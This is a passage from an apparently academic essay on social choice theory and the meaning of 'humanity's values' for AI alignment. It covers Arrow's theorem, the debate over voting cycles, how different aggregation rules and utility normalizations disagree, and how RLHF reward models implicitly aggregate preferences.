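Mackie's main reply is that cycles seldom happen. Older calculations that made them look common assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much less probable. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, cites measurements by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues (2006), among others, as evidence that cycles are absent or trivial among the preferences of large electorates. This does not surprise him, because he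 thinks people's rankings must be correlated when they live in the same world and share a basic nature. In his view, we need a voting rule for the worlds that people are likely to inhabit, not for all possible worlds.

This evidence mostly concerns voters who choose from a short list. Ingham (2013) points out that the result is different when people divide a budget among three or more uses. If each person has an ideal division and prefers compromises to extremes, there is almost never a division that would win or tie a majority vote against every other. Where one exists, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can remove it. Mackie objects that experimental committees in such settings reach stable, moderate decisions. But, as Ingham replies, a committee can settle on a policy and keep it even though, for every available policy, a majority would prefer another. A superintelligence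 dividing resources among many purposes would face options of this kind, so the surveys of voters offer little reassurance about that case.

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that the frequency of cycles is irrelevant. Arrow's theorem is a mathematical result about functions, and each of its many applications needs its own defense of the theorem's conditions. One application treats the function as a voting rule. Another treats it as a definition of the popular will, which gives, for each profile, what "the people" prefer. These applications differ, because a populist who complains that an election thwarted the people's will does not mean that officials miscounted the votes.

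Ingham argues against the principle that an election's outcome is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other available outcome. He imagines an election among three candidates in which everyone is informed, decent and sincere, the campaigns are honest, and the count is accurate, but for each candidate, a majority prefers one of the others. If "the people prefer" means "a majority prefers", the principle implies that nobody could legitimately win. Ingham thinks this is absurd, because everyone has behaved as democrats should. Such an election is improbable, but so is the trolley problem, which philosophers still use to test moral principles.

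He then turns the story into a template. The populist supplies a definition of the popular will, and Ingham looks for a profile in which every candidate is worse than some other candidate by that definition. If he finds one, he puts it into the same blameless election. The template works against a large class of definitions. Suppose that a definition treats all people alike, treats all options alike, never counts added support against an option, and lets certain coalitions settle each comparison. Then it amounts to a rule that places one option above another when at least *q* of the *n* people strictly prefer it. Ingham draws on a textbook by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (1999) for the result that any such rule with *q* smaller than *n* cycles for some profile once the number of options is at least

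1 / (1 − *q*/*n*).

A rule that requires a three-quarters majority can produce a cycle with four options. Suppose people divide into four equal groups with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of the four groups prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. With *k* groups and *k* options arranged this way, all but one group share each preference in the cycle, a fraction of (*k* − 1)/*k*, so a rule that requires a larger majority can still produce a cycle if there are more options. A 99 percent rule can do so with 100 options. A superintelligence would consider many more than that, so supermajority rules offer no general protection against cycles.

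### Must a definition work in every possible case?

Ingham's argument applies only partly to "humanity's values". The populist he discusses makes a claim about legitimacy in every possible election, so even one imaginary election with no legitimate outcome counts against it. Someone who tells a machine to serve humanity's values makes no such claim. "The tallest person in the room" picks out one person unless two people tie. In the same way, "what the majority prefers" might pick out a ranking of the futures for the actual population even if it fails to for some other population. The rarity of cycles would therefore be a relevant defense of "humanity's values".

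The economists Ian Little and Paul Samuelson made a similar objection to Arrow himself. They wanted a social ordering for the preferences people actually have, and saw no reason why it should resemble the ordering for some other set of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this approach escapes the theorem, because independence restricts the ordering only when different profiles are compared. Other economists later proved versions for a single profile, but these need a stronger condition, which is that the collective ranking must treat two pairs of options alike if the pattern of people's preferences is the same for both pairs. Samuelson ridiculed this condition, and an example shows why. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and each wants more for himself. Peter opposes a transfer to Paul, and Paul favors it. They would have the same preferences about that transfer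 if Peter were poor and Paul were rich, so the condition would require the same verdict on taking from a rich man as on taking from a poor one.

The definition must cover a range of profiles, though perhaps not every logically possible one. People also talk about the values of humanity in 1700, and a machine that served humanity for a century would have to keep up as values changed. If the definition drops every connection between profiles, so that the ordering for today's population need not resemble the ordering for any other, there are few constraints on what today's ordering could be, and too many orderings would qualify.

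### Which conditions belong to the meaning?

Non-dictatorship and unanimity are the easiest conditions to accept, but people can agree unanimously because of mistaken beliefs. *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who is likely to win. Unanimity is more convincing when the options are complete outcomes, as the four futures are, and when people's preferences between them don't rest on mistakes.

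The ordering condition is stricter than ordinary speech about what a group wants. Ingham calls intransitive group preferences "strange but not oxymoronic", and he doesn't claim that the popular will must be transitive by definition. But a machine acting on intransitive preferences could choose a different future for humanity depending on the order in which it compared the options. Suppose it serves the three equal groups by comparing futures two at a time and keeping whichever one the majority prefers. If it starts with Large and Steady, it keeps Large and then replaces it with Dwindle. If it starts with Steady and Dwindle, it keeps Steady and then replaces it with Large.

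One response is to treat the options in a cycle as tied. Mackie shows that this can be very unfair, although it looks fair when three equal groups produce the cycle. For example, if one person ranks X, Y, Z, 49 people rank Z, X, Y, and another 49 rank Y, Z, X, then majorities of 50 out of 99 prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while 98 people prefer Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, but it would be odd to say that the group is indifferent between Z and X.

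A weaker condition would require strict preferences to be transitive, but not ties. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, every rule this permits is an oligarchy, meaning that some group prevails whenever its members all agree, and each member can veto any strict collective preference that goes against their own. The group could be all of humanity, but then every disagreement would count as a tie, and the ranking would reliably settle only what everyone agrees on. The same is true if the collective ranking is allowed to have gaps.

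Independence is the most disputed condition, and Ingham and Mackie disagree sharply about it. Ingham argues that to say the people prefer x to y is to say something about their attitudes to x and y. He doubts that a definition still captures this ordinary idea if the people's preference between Steady and Large can reverse when individuals change their minds only about Dwindle. Mackie thinks that almost nobody would accept independence on reflection. He describes an election in which 51 people rank A, B, C, while 35 rank B, C, A and 14 rank C, B, A. A beats B by 51 votes to 49. But 49 people rank A last, and all 100 rank B first or second, so many people would say that the group as a whole favors B. Independence rules out this reasoning because it relies on where people rank C.

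Mackie also cites an experiment by Todd Davies and colleagues (2006), who showed people various profiles and asked which option should be chosen for the group. Almost all of them gave answers that violated independence. This is good evidence against the claim that independence is obvious, though the subjects were judging what a group should do, not quite what it prefers. Arrow's proof also needs independence to infer that people who get their way in one contrived profile will always get their way. Without it, rules such as Borda counting, which gives options points for their places in people's rankings, always produce an ordering. Ingham accepts that his template doesn't work against a definition based on Borda counting, so his case against such a definition rests on independence.

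A common argument for independence is that it protects against strategic voting. Borda counting, for example, gives voters a reason to rank their favorite's main rival last even if they quite like the rival. Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) separately proved that if a rule accepts every profile, always selects a single winner, has at least three possible winners and is not a dictatorship, then in some profile someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

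Manipulation matters a great deal to anyone who has to find out what people want by asking them. It does not affect what "humanity's values" refers to, because a definition uses people's actual rankings, whatever they report. Patients may exaggerate their pain to get stronger medicine, but there is still a fact about how much pain they are in. The danger of manipulation is therefore a reason to want independence in a voting system, but it does not show that independence is part of what the phrase means.

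The last requirement, that a rule use only people's rankings, is easy to miss because Arrow built it into his framework instead of listing it as a condition. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he excluded information about how strongly people want things. This is reasonable in an election, since ballots can't reliably measure strength of feeling. It is much less natural in an account of what humanity values, because valuing something ordinarily means caring about it to some degree. If a billion people cared desperately about an outcome and slightly more than a billion had a faint preference against it, few people would think the headcount was all we needed to know.

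Ingham grants this point in a footnote, where he invites readers who think that the popular will depends on more than rankings to "get off the train". But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the theorem still holds when each person's strength of feeling is measured on a separate scale, with no way to convert one scale into another. To escape the theorem with this kind of information, we have to compare utilities between people. Some rules then satisfy the other conditions, but anyone who takes this way out must defend a particular comparison.

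### Majorities that contradict themselves

Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that collective values can run into trouble even where there is no cycle. Their subject was judgments, which can be logically connected in ways that separate votes ignore. Suppose Large contains an enormous amount of happiness and some extreme suffering. Ana, Ben and Chloe all agree that Large is better than Steady if, and only if, two principles are both true: that creating happy people is good in itself, and that enough happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. They judge as follows:

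| | Creating happy people is good in itself | Enough happiness can outweigh extreme suffering | Large is better than Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both principles and rejects what follows from them. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts, where one majority of judges can find that there was a contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all people alike, decide each proposition by applying the same test to people's judgments on that proposition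 alone, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments.

As with Arrow's theorem, one can avoid the result by rejecting a condition. An obvious candidate is the requirement to decide each proposition separately, since it ignores the connections between propositions that cause the inconsistency. A machine could work out what the majority's principles imply and choose Large, or it could set the principles aside and follow the majority's verdict on the outcomes, which is Steady. Both procedures produce a consistent result, and "humanity's values" could plausibly mean either the principles people believe in or the outcomes they want.

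The dilemma is a harder problem for Mackie's defense than a cycle would be, because Ben and Chloe's preference for Steady is part of the orderly profile this example began with. Evidence that people's rankings seldom cycle doesn't show that the principles a majority accepts would recommend the option a majority wants. Developers face a similar choice between training a language model on people's verdicts about its answers and training it on a written list of principles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the list also results from aggregating people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

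### How AI papers use the theorem

Several papers on AI cite Arrow in support of claims that his theorem doesn't establish. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* concludes that no coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial at once. But the paper also accepts that aggregate human welfare has risen over time, despite uneven gains and serious losses. That judgment requires weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, which is a kind of comparison that Arrow excluded. If such comparisons make sense, they can also help to define society's interest. If they don't, the paper's claim about aggregate welfare is doubtful too.

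*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback and infers that there is "no unique voting rule" that respects democratic norms. This misstates the result, which is that no rule meets Arrow's conditions. There may well be several acceptable rules, none of them uniquely correct, and that would support the critic just as well, but showing it requires a different argument.

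Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more cautious. He cites Eckersley (2018) for the claim that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement, which is close to what the impossibility theorems show. He uses this claim as part of his case that alignment is not well defined, but that conclusion needs much more argument. No car is at once the fastest, the safest and the cheapest, but "a good car for this family" may still have a definite meaning. The same could be true of "humanity's values". Großmann also considers a proposal to replace the search for correct values with a fair process, and replies that someone must then define a fair process. This is a better argument than the one from impossibility, because it applies even to rules that work.

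Specialists in social choice usually treat the theorem as a starting point. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes how it led to a large literature on what is possible under weaker conditions. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the standard way of learning a score from human comparisons would rank a model's answers as Borda counting does if the data were ideal, so it violates Arrow's independence condition.

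*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) constructs collective objectives directly from people's utilities. It derives ways of training a system to maximize the sum of those utilities, subject to limits on how much any person or group may be harmed. The researchers tried these methods on real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution by charities, trolley problems and the responses of language models. Their results show that Arrow's theorem does not rule out collective objectives. They give less support to the idea that "humanity's values" already referred to one particular objective, since whoever sets the limits on harm also changes the objective.

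## Why different ways of combining values give different answers

Anyone who gives up one of Arrow's conditions has many rules to choose from. The choice would be harmless if the rules always agreed, but they don't. Suppose that 100 people rank three possible futures, X, Y and Z:

| Number of people | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | X | Y | Z |
| 20 | X | Z | Y |
| 4 | Y | X | Z |
| 20 | Y | Z | X |
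| 31 | Z | Y | X |

*Plurality* counts only first choices, so it puts X first with 45, ahead of Z with 31 and Y with 24. Borda counting gives two points for a first place and one for a second, which puts Y first with 104 points, ahead of Z with 102 and X with 94. Majority comparison puts Z first, because 51 people prefer Z to X and 51 prefer Z to Y. This makes Z a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. Y beats X by 55 to 45, so the majority ranking is Z, Y, X, with no cycle.

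| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | X | Z | Y |
| Borda counting | Y | Z | X |
| Majority comparison | Z | Y | X |

No two futures are in the same order under all three rules. If all three are admissible readings of "the group's values", it is never definitely true that the group prefers one of these futures to another. The unanimity condition doesn't apply to any pair, because people disagree about every one.

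Each winner has something in its favor. More people rank X first than any other option, although 51 people rank it last. Y is acceptable to the most people, since 80 rank it first or second. Z would beat either X or Y in a two-way vote, but only narrowly.

Plurality and Borda counting are both *positional rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place earns *s* points and a last place earns nothing, so that *s* is 0 for plurality and ½ for Borda counting. The totals are then 45 + 4*s* for X, 24 + 56*s* for Y and 31 + 40*s* for Z. X comes first if *s* is below about 0.39, Z if *s* is between about 0.39 and 0.44, and Y if *s* is higher. X and Y swap second and third place when *s* is about 0.40, so the same individual rankings produce four different overall rankings, depending only on how many points a second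 place earns.

### How often the rules disagree

Four is the most that positional rules can produce with three options. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives the general formula: one profile can yield up to

(*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)!

different rankings of *n* options without ties. That is more than three million for ten options, and more than 19 trillion for the 16 candidates who began the French presidential election of 2002. With four or more options, there are profiles in which every option comes first under some positional rule and last under another.

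These results show what can happen but not how often it happens. Saari also reports a calculation, made with Tataru, that the choice of positional rule affects the outcome in 69 percent of close three-candidate elections. The figure is limited to close elections because the calculation assumes that all six possible rankings are equally common on average. This leaves the candidates nearly tied, so small chance differences in the votes decide who comes out ahead under each rule.

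Researchers who study real ballots find much more agreement between voting rules. In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues analyzed eight presidential elections of the American Psychological Association from 1998 to 2005, each with five candidates and tens of thousands of voters. They drew 10,000 random samples from each set of ballots to see whether small changes in turnout or counting would alter the result. In six of the eight elections, plurality, Borda counting and majority comparison chose the same winner in more than 99 percent of the samples. When they generated rankings at random, the three rules agreed less than half the time. None of the elections showed a majority cycle.

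The two exceptions were the elections of 1999 and 2005. In 1999 the rules probably agreed, but the margins were too narrow to be sure. In 2005 the answer depended on how the researchers interpreted ballots that left some candidates unranked. All three rules agreed in only 2 percent of the samples when the researchers assumed that voters preferred everyone they ranked to everyone they didn't, but in 63 percent when they assumed nothing about voters' preferences for unranked candidates. The rules also agreed more about winners than about full rankings. In 2003, for example, plurality swapped the candidates that the other two rules placed third and fourth.

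Saari's findings are compatible with those of Regenwetter and colleagues. In a large electorate, the underlying pattern of preferences determines whether the rules agree, so, as Regenwetter and colleagues say, how often they disagree depends on the preferences of actual people. This is a fair challenge to the argument's fourth premise, that the rules disagree on questions that matter, because the critic cannot establish that premise with invented preferences for 100 people.

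But psychologists electing a president are a poor model for humanity choosing its future. Candidates have to seek nomination and appeal to a broad public, which removes most of the strange options before the vote. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 74 percent of 22,309 internet polls. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties rather than cycles. Still, the contrast suggests that elections usually produce a Condorcet winner partly because of the kinds of choices they offer.

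The number of options also matters. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* reports that, in hypothetical electorates where a Condorcet winner exists, the chance that plurality selects it falls from 88 percent with three options to 61 percent with five. The chance for Borda counting falls less, from 91 to 85 percent. A population choosing among futures would have far more than five options, and nobody has asked a representative sample of humanity to rank them. All these rules would rank Plague last, because everyone does. We can't tell from the election data whether they would agree about Large and Steady.

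With a long list of futures, someone also has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose we add a future that differs from Z in one trivial detail, and everyone ranks it just below Z. Borda counting now awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Z gets 202 points, Y 153 and X 143, so Z replaces Y as the winner. If we instead add a near-copy of X that everyone ranks just below X, then X wins with 194 points, against 159 for Y and 153 for Z. Nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Futures can differ in endless small ways, and we can't work out from people's rankings how finely to divide them.

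Majority comparison avoids this problem, because adding a near-copy doesn't change any of the contests between the original options. Saari nevertheless favors Borda counting, which he shows is much more consistent than other positional rules when candidates drop out. With three options, it is the only positional rule under which an option that loses to both of the others can never come first. Plurality puts X first in the profile of 100 people, even though X loses to both Y and Z.

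Someone who thinks "humanity's values" has a definite meaning has good reason to reject some rules as poor readings of the phrase. Plurality looks like a poor reading, because it ignores everything people think about the options below their favorite. But Borda counting and majority comparison still disagree about whether Y or Z comes first, and there are reasons to prefer each rule.

### Adding up strength of preference

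Every rule so far has used only rankings. Perhaps they disagree because they all try to reconstruct, from too little information, how much people care. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using that information directly and adding people's utilities together. His theorem, from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns preferences over lotteries, in which outcomes have known probabilities. It makes three assumptions:

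- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average.
- The collective preference satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preference is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved that the collective utility of any outcome *x* must then, apart from a constant, be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

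*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Harsanyi's assumptions look modest, but they exclude some attractive alternatives to adding up people's utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but multiplying the utilities favors the first option, by 4 to 3 if there are two people. Anyone who thinks the product better represents what the group values must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

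Critics usually object to the second assumption. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that it ignores the value of giving people a fair chance. Suppose again that Ana and Ben each have a sick child and there is one dose of medicine. If the collective preference ranks giving the dose to Ana's child and giving it to Ben's equally, the axioms require it to rank tossing a coin equally with both. Many people would say the coin toss is better, because it gives both children a chance.

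Even if we accept the theorem, it does not determine the weights. A person's utility numbers show only how their own gains compare with one another. Ana gives Large 10, Steady 4 and Dwindle 2, so for her the step from Steady to Large is three times as big as the step from Dwindle to Steady. Doubling all her numbers preserves that ratio and every choice she would make between lotteries, but it also doubles her influence on the sum. With the original numbers, Large beats Steady by 17 to 13. If we divide Ana's numbers by four, which describes her preferences equally well, Steady wins by 10 to 9.5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing a weighted sum, but leaves the designer to supply the weights.

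One solution is to put everyone's numbers on a common scale by a fixed procedure. *Equal-range* normalization sets each person's best option at 1 and their worst at 0. *Equal-variance* normalization rescales the numbers so that each person's have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Both procedures are meant to give people an equal say. Applied to Ana, Ben and Chloe, they give these winners:

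| | Plague on the list | Plague off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | Large | Large and Steady tie |
| Equal variance | Large | Steady |

Everyone ranks Plague last, yet the result depends on whether we include it. With Plague on the list, Ben's numbers run from 0 to 5. Without it they run from 3 to 5, so equal-range normalization multiplies the gaps between his remaining numbers by 2.5, but Ana's and Chloe's by only 1.25. Whoever draws up the list of futures therefore affects how much weight each person's preferences get, even by adding options that nobody would choose.

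The two procedures also favor different kinds of people. Suppose there are 100 possible futures. One person objects to one of them and likes the rest equally. A second person likes half of the futures equally, including the one the first person objects to, and dislikes the other half equally. When the two disagree about a pair of futures, equal-range normalization gives their preferences the same strength, so they cancel out. Equal-variance normalization gives the first person's preference about five times the strength of the second's, because almost all of the first person's numbers are the same. One can defend this as fair to people who care about a single issue, or criticize it for giving people more influence because they care about little else.

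Neither procedure measures how much people care. Someone who is nearly indifferent to everything gets the same range as someone who is desperate. Yet people often judge how much others care, as when a father decides which of two crying children is more upset. Some of these judgments seem plainly right, but it is hard to say what makes them right.

The philosopher Christian List compares this problem to translation. W. V. Quine argued that two manuals for translating an unfamiliar language could fit everything its speakers say and do, yet give the same sentence different meanings. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), List argues that even the strongest kind of evidence he considers about people's utilities fits more than one way of comparing them. If no further fact settles which way is correct, the comparisons are indeterminate. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons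 of the Good*, is more optimistic and holds that such comparisons are hard to know but not impossible.

List thinks there is a non-arbitrary way to decide between comparisons that fit the evidence equally well, so comparisons are possible in principle even if they are not empirically meaningful. A canonical aggregate is one that requires no arbitrary choice, so a defender could accept that no brain scan will ever reveal the exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's, and still hold that one rate is the right one to use. But the defender would need reasons that favor a single rate, and the cases for equal range and equal variance are both non-arbitrary but lead to different answers.

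Rough comparisons may be enough for some questions. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without exact weights. Sen proposed that we consider a range of reasonable weights and accept whatever holds for all of them, which is the same idea as supervaluation. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, Large beats Steady as long as a point on Ben's and Chloe's scales is worth less than three points on Ana's. If every reasonable comparison falls within that limit, Large has the higher sum and we don't need to settle on one set of weights. This is probably the best way to get a definite answer from strength of preference, but it works only where the margins are large compared with our uncertainty about the weights.

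### Whose values count

So far we have assumed that we know whose utilities go into the sum. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three kinds of decisions that designers face: whose values to include (*standing*), how to find out what those values are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). He argues that writers on AI have concentrated on measurement and social choice theorists on aggregation, but that all three raise serious difficulties. In his view, how designers settle them can matter more than whether they use social choice at all.

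How values are measured can change the answer even for one person. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on her driving would speed, while one trained on her questionnaire answers would save energy. The choice of method also greatly affects answers to questions about the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how heavily people discount later gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 percent to infinity. At a negative rate, a later benefit counts for more than an earlier one, and at an infinite rate, a later benefit counts for nothing. Some of the variation came from what researchers asked about, but much of it seemed to come from how they asked.

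Standing, or whose values are counted, determines who "humanity" includes. Baum points out that about a quarter of living people are under 15, and that excluding them would change the result on subjects where the young and the old disagree. Excluding even a few people can change a result. If three of the 31 people who rank Z first were excluded as too young, Z would lose to both X and Y by 49 to 48, and majority comparison would put Y first.

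A commenter on the Arbital entry about coherent extrapolated volition lists several weightings that people might demand. One could give equal weight to everyone now alive or to everyone who has ever lived, or could include future generations or every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate. Someone rich might prefer to weight people by their current influence. The commenter doubts that any of these is so natural that nobody could reasonably argue for another, and adds that equal weights are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid conflict over AI, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation matters most.

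The Arbital entry defends counting everyone now alive because this is a simple boundary that includes everybody who can take part in politics, and the dead cannot object to being left out. If living people would decide after reflection that they ought to respect the wishes of the dead or protect animals, the machine would do so on their behalf.

The ordinary meaning of "humanity's values" rules out some of these options. A wasp's wishes are not part of humanity's values, even if humanity should care about wasps. It would be strange to say that a billionaire's values make up a larger share of them than a farmer's do. And because people speak of humanity's values in 1700 or today, the phrase usually seems to refer to the people alive at a particular time. Equal weight for everyone alive at that time is therefore a more natural reading than most of the alternatives, and the question is less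 open than the commenter's list suggests.

But the phrase leaves open whether a newborn has values to count, and what to do about people who will be born next year and live with the consequences. Baum also raises the possibility of AI systems with moral standing. Such systems would be easy to copy, so a rule that gave each individual equal weight could give the most influence to whoever made the most copies. "Humanity" excludes them if it means the biological species, though not everyone would accept that biology should determine whose values a machine serves.

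The Arbital entry's suggestion that the living can extend consideration to others is sensible, but it makes the interests of future people depend on how much the living care about them. Baum compares this to women in the United States and elsewhere first gaining the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers cannot leave standing, measurement and aggregation to the AI, because these decisions determine how the AI would reach any answer. He is right that designers cannot avoid influencing the result, though he accepts that social choice can reduce how much they impose their own views.

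### Letting people choose the rule

People could vote on which rule to use, but counting that vote would also take a rule. In the profile of 100 people, plurality selects X, Borda counting selects Y and majority comparison selects Z. If people care only about outcomes, they will rank the rules exactly as they rank the futures those rules select. Each rule, applied to these rankings, will then select itself. A further vote on how to hold this vote would give the same three results.

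A rule that always chooses itself over its rivals could end the regress. Semih Koray studied such rules in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000). He called a rule self-selective if it picks itself from any finite set of rival rules when people rank the rules by what each would choose. He proved that, among rules that respect unanimous preferences and treat all options alike, only dictatorships are self-selective whatever people's preferences are.

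Borda counting can fail this test. It chose itself over two rivals, but the result changes if majority comparison is the only rival. With two options, Borda counting gives the same result as a majority vote. Majority comparison would select Z and Borda counting would select Y, and 51 of the 100 people prefer Z, so Borda counting chooses majority comparison over itself.

Majority comparison passes in this profile but fails when there is a cycle. In the cycle among the expanders, the all-or-nothing group and the cautious, it needs a tie-breaker. Suppose the tie-breaker selects Large. Two-thirds of the people prefer a rival rule that selects Dwindle, so majority comparison would choose the rival. The same problem arises whichever future the tie-breaker selects, because a majority prefers another one.

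Koray's theorem assumes that people judge rules purely by their results, and people often don't. Someone can believe that a fair election put the wrong party in power and still want to keep elections. If nearly everyone thought Borda counting was the fairest way to combine values, most rules for choosing a rule would select it, and the regress would stop. This would solve the problem, but people might not agree that much about procedures. The answer would also depend on which rule people had agreed to use, and they could agree on a different one next year without changing what they value.

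### The rules that AI training already uses

Developers who train language models on human feedback do not wait for people to agree on a rule. Annotators usually compare two answers to a prompt, and the scoring function, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its scores then guide the language model's training. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that an annotator will prefer answer A to answer B as

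1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the score. Equal scores mean a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.

This formula works well if annotators are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. When they want different things, training still gives each answer a single score and treats their disagreement as noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains why the resulting ranking matches Borda counting when data is unlimited and each answer has its own score. Under these conditions, training stops when each answer's predicted average win rate against the others equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they win on average, which is the Borda order. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation long before it was applied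 to language models.

Many developers clean up their data before training by keeping only the majority's verdict when annotators disagree about a pair of answers. This changes the rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Suppose X, Y and Z in the profile of 100 people are three answers to a prompt instead of three futures. Training on all the comparisons would give Y the highest score, but training on only the majority verdicts would give Z the highest score.

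A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It trains a model so that people prefer its answers as often as possible, whatever answers a rival model gives. For a single prompt and a fixed list of answers, the ideal result is a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for giving each answer that no other set can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives that answer, so here it would choose Z. In a cycle between three equal groups, it would give each answer a third of the time. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which can give different answers on different occasions. But humanity gets only one future, and whichever one the lottery picked, two-thirds of people would have preferred another.

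The survey also compares these methods by how much total utility they can lose. They can lose utility because comparisons reveal little about strength of preference. Suppose that in one population 60 people slightly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer B, while in another 60 strongly prefer A and 40 slightly prefer B. If everyone reports their preference accurately, both populations favor A by 60 to 40, even though total utility may be higher with B in the first and is higher with A in the second. No method that uses only these results can distinguish the two populations.

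Theorists measure the resulting loss by *distortion*, the largest possible ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total a method achieves. Their results assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably annotators pick the answer they prefer. When η is large, every method that uses one comparison per annotator has a distortion of at least about η/2, and Nash learning achieves this minimum. The standard method's distortion is at least about η and might grow as fast as η². This is a good argument for Nash learning, but it already assumes that the goal is to maximize total utility, with everyone's utilities limited to the same range.

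Practical reward models have problems that no voting rule would have. They have to generalize to answers that no annotator has seen, so they cannot score each answer independently. As a result, a simple reward model can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. Paraphrases can also distort the scores, because language models produce many versions of the same answer and each one counts as a separate option. Researchers have corrected for this by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbors. Someone must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbors, which is the same difficulty as deciding when two futures count as one.

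The survey reports that, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, but one is not. With that information, developers could optimize for the sum of people's utilities, the product, or any other combination.

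## Whether shared values are enough

Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about how many people should live in the far future, but none of them wants a disease to kill everyone next year. One way to give "humanity's values" a definite meaning is to define them as the values that people share, like this one. We would then not need to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

### The unanimity ordering

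The *unanimity ordering* makes this idea exact. It ranks one option above another if everyone strictly prefers the first, and otherwise leaves the two unranked, so it includes only the rankings that the unanimity condition requires. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, it ranks Plague last and leaves the other three futures unranked against each other.

The unanimity ordering can't contain a cycle, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, then everyone also prefers A to C. It satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the demand for a complete ranking. Weymark proved in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that under Arrow's other conditions, a transitive ranking with gaps must come from an oligarchy in which any two members who disagree about a pair of options leave it unranked. If the rule treats all people alike, the oligarchy must be everyone, and when nobody's own ranking contains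 ties, the only rule left is the unanimity ordering. This is a good argument that the ordering is not arbitrary, since it follows from general conditions without choosing weights or deciding how many points a second place is worth. A critic can still ask why we should give up completeness rather than another of Arrow's conditions, such as independence.

Amartya Sen spent much of his career defending incomplete rankings. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. However hard he thinks, Ashraf may be unable to rank either choice at least as high as the other. He can still easily judge that losing Nineveh would be better than losing all of Syria. Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative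 is better. Both of Ashraf's options are then maximal and neither is optimal, and he can reasonably choose either. Someone who refuses to act until he has found the best option resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks.

Large, Steady and Dwindle are all maximal in the unanimity ordering, so a machine that followed it could avoid Plague and pick any of the other three. If it picked Dwindle, it would be choosing a future that Ana and Chloe both rank below Large and Steady. Sen's argument shows that this choice would not be irrational, but not that it would serve the group's values any better than Steady would.

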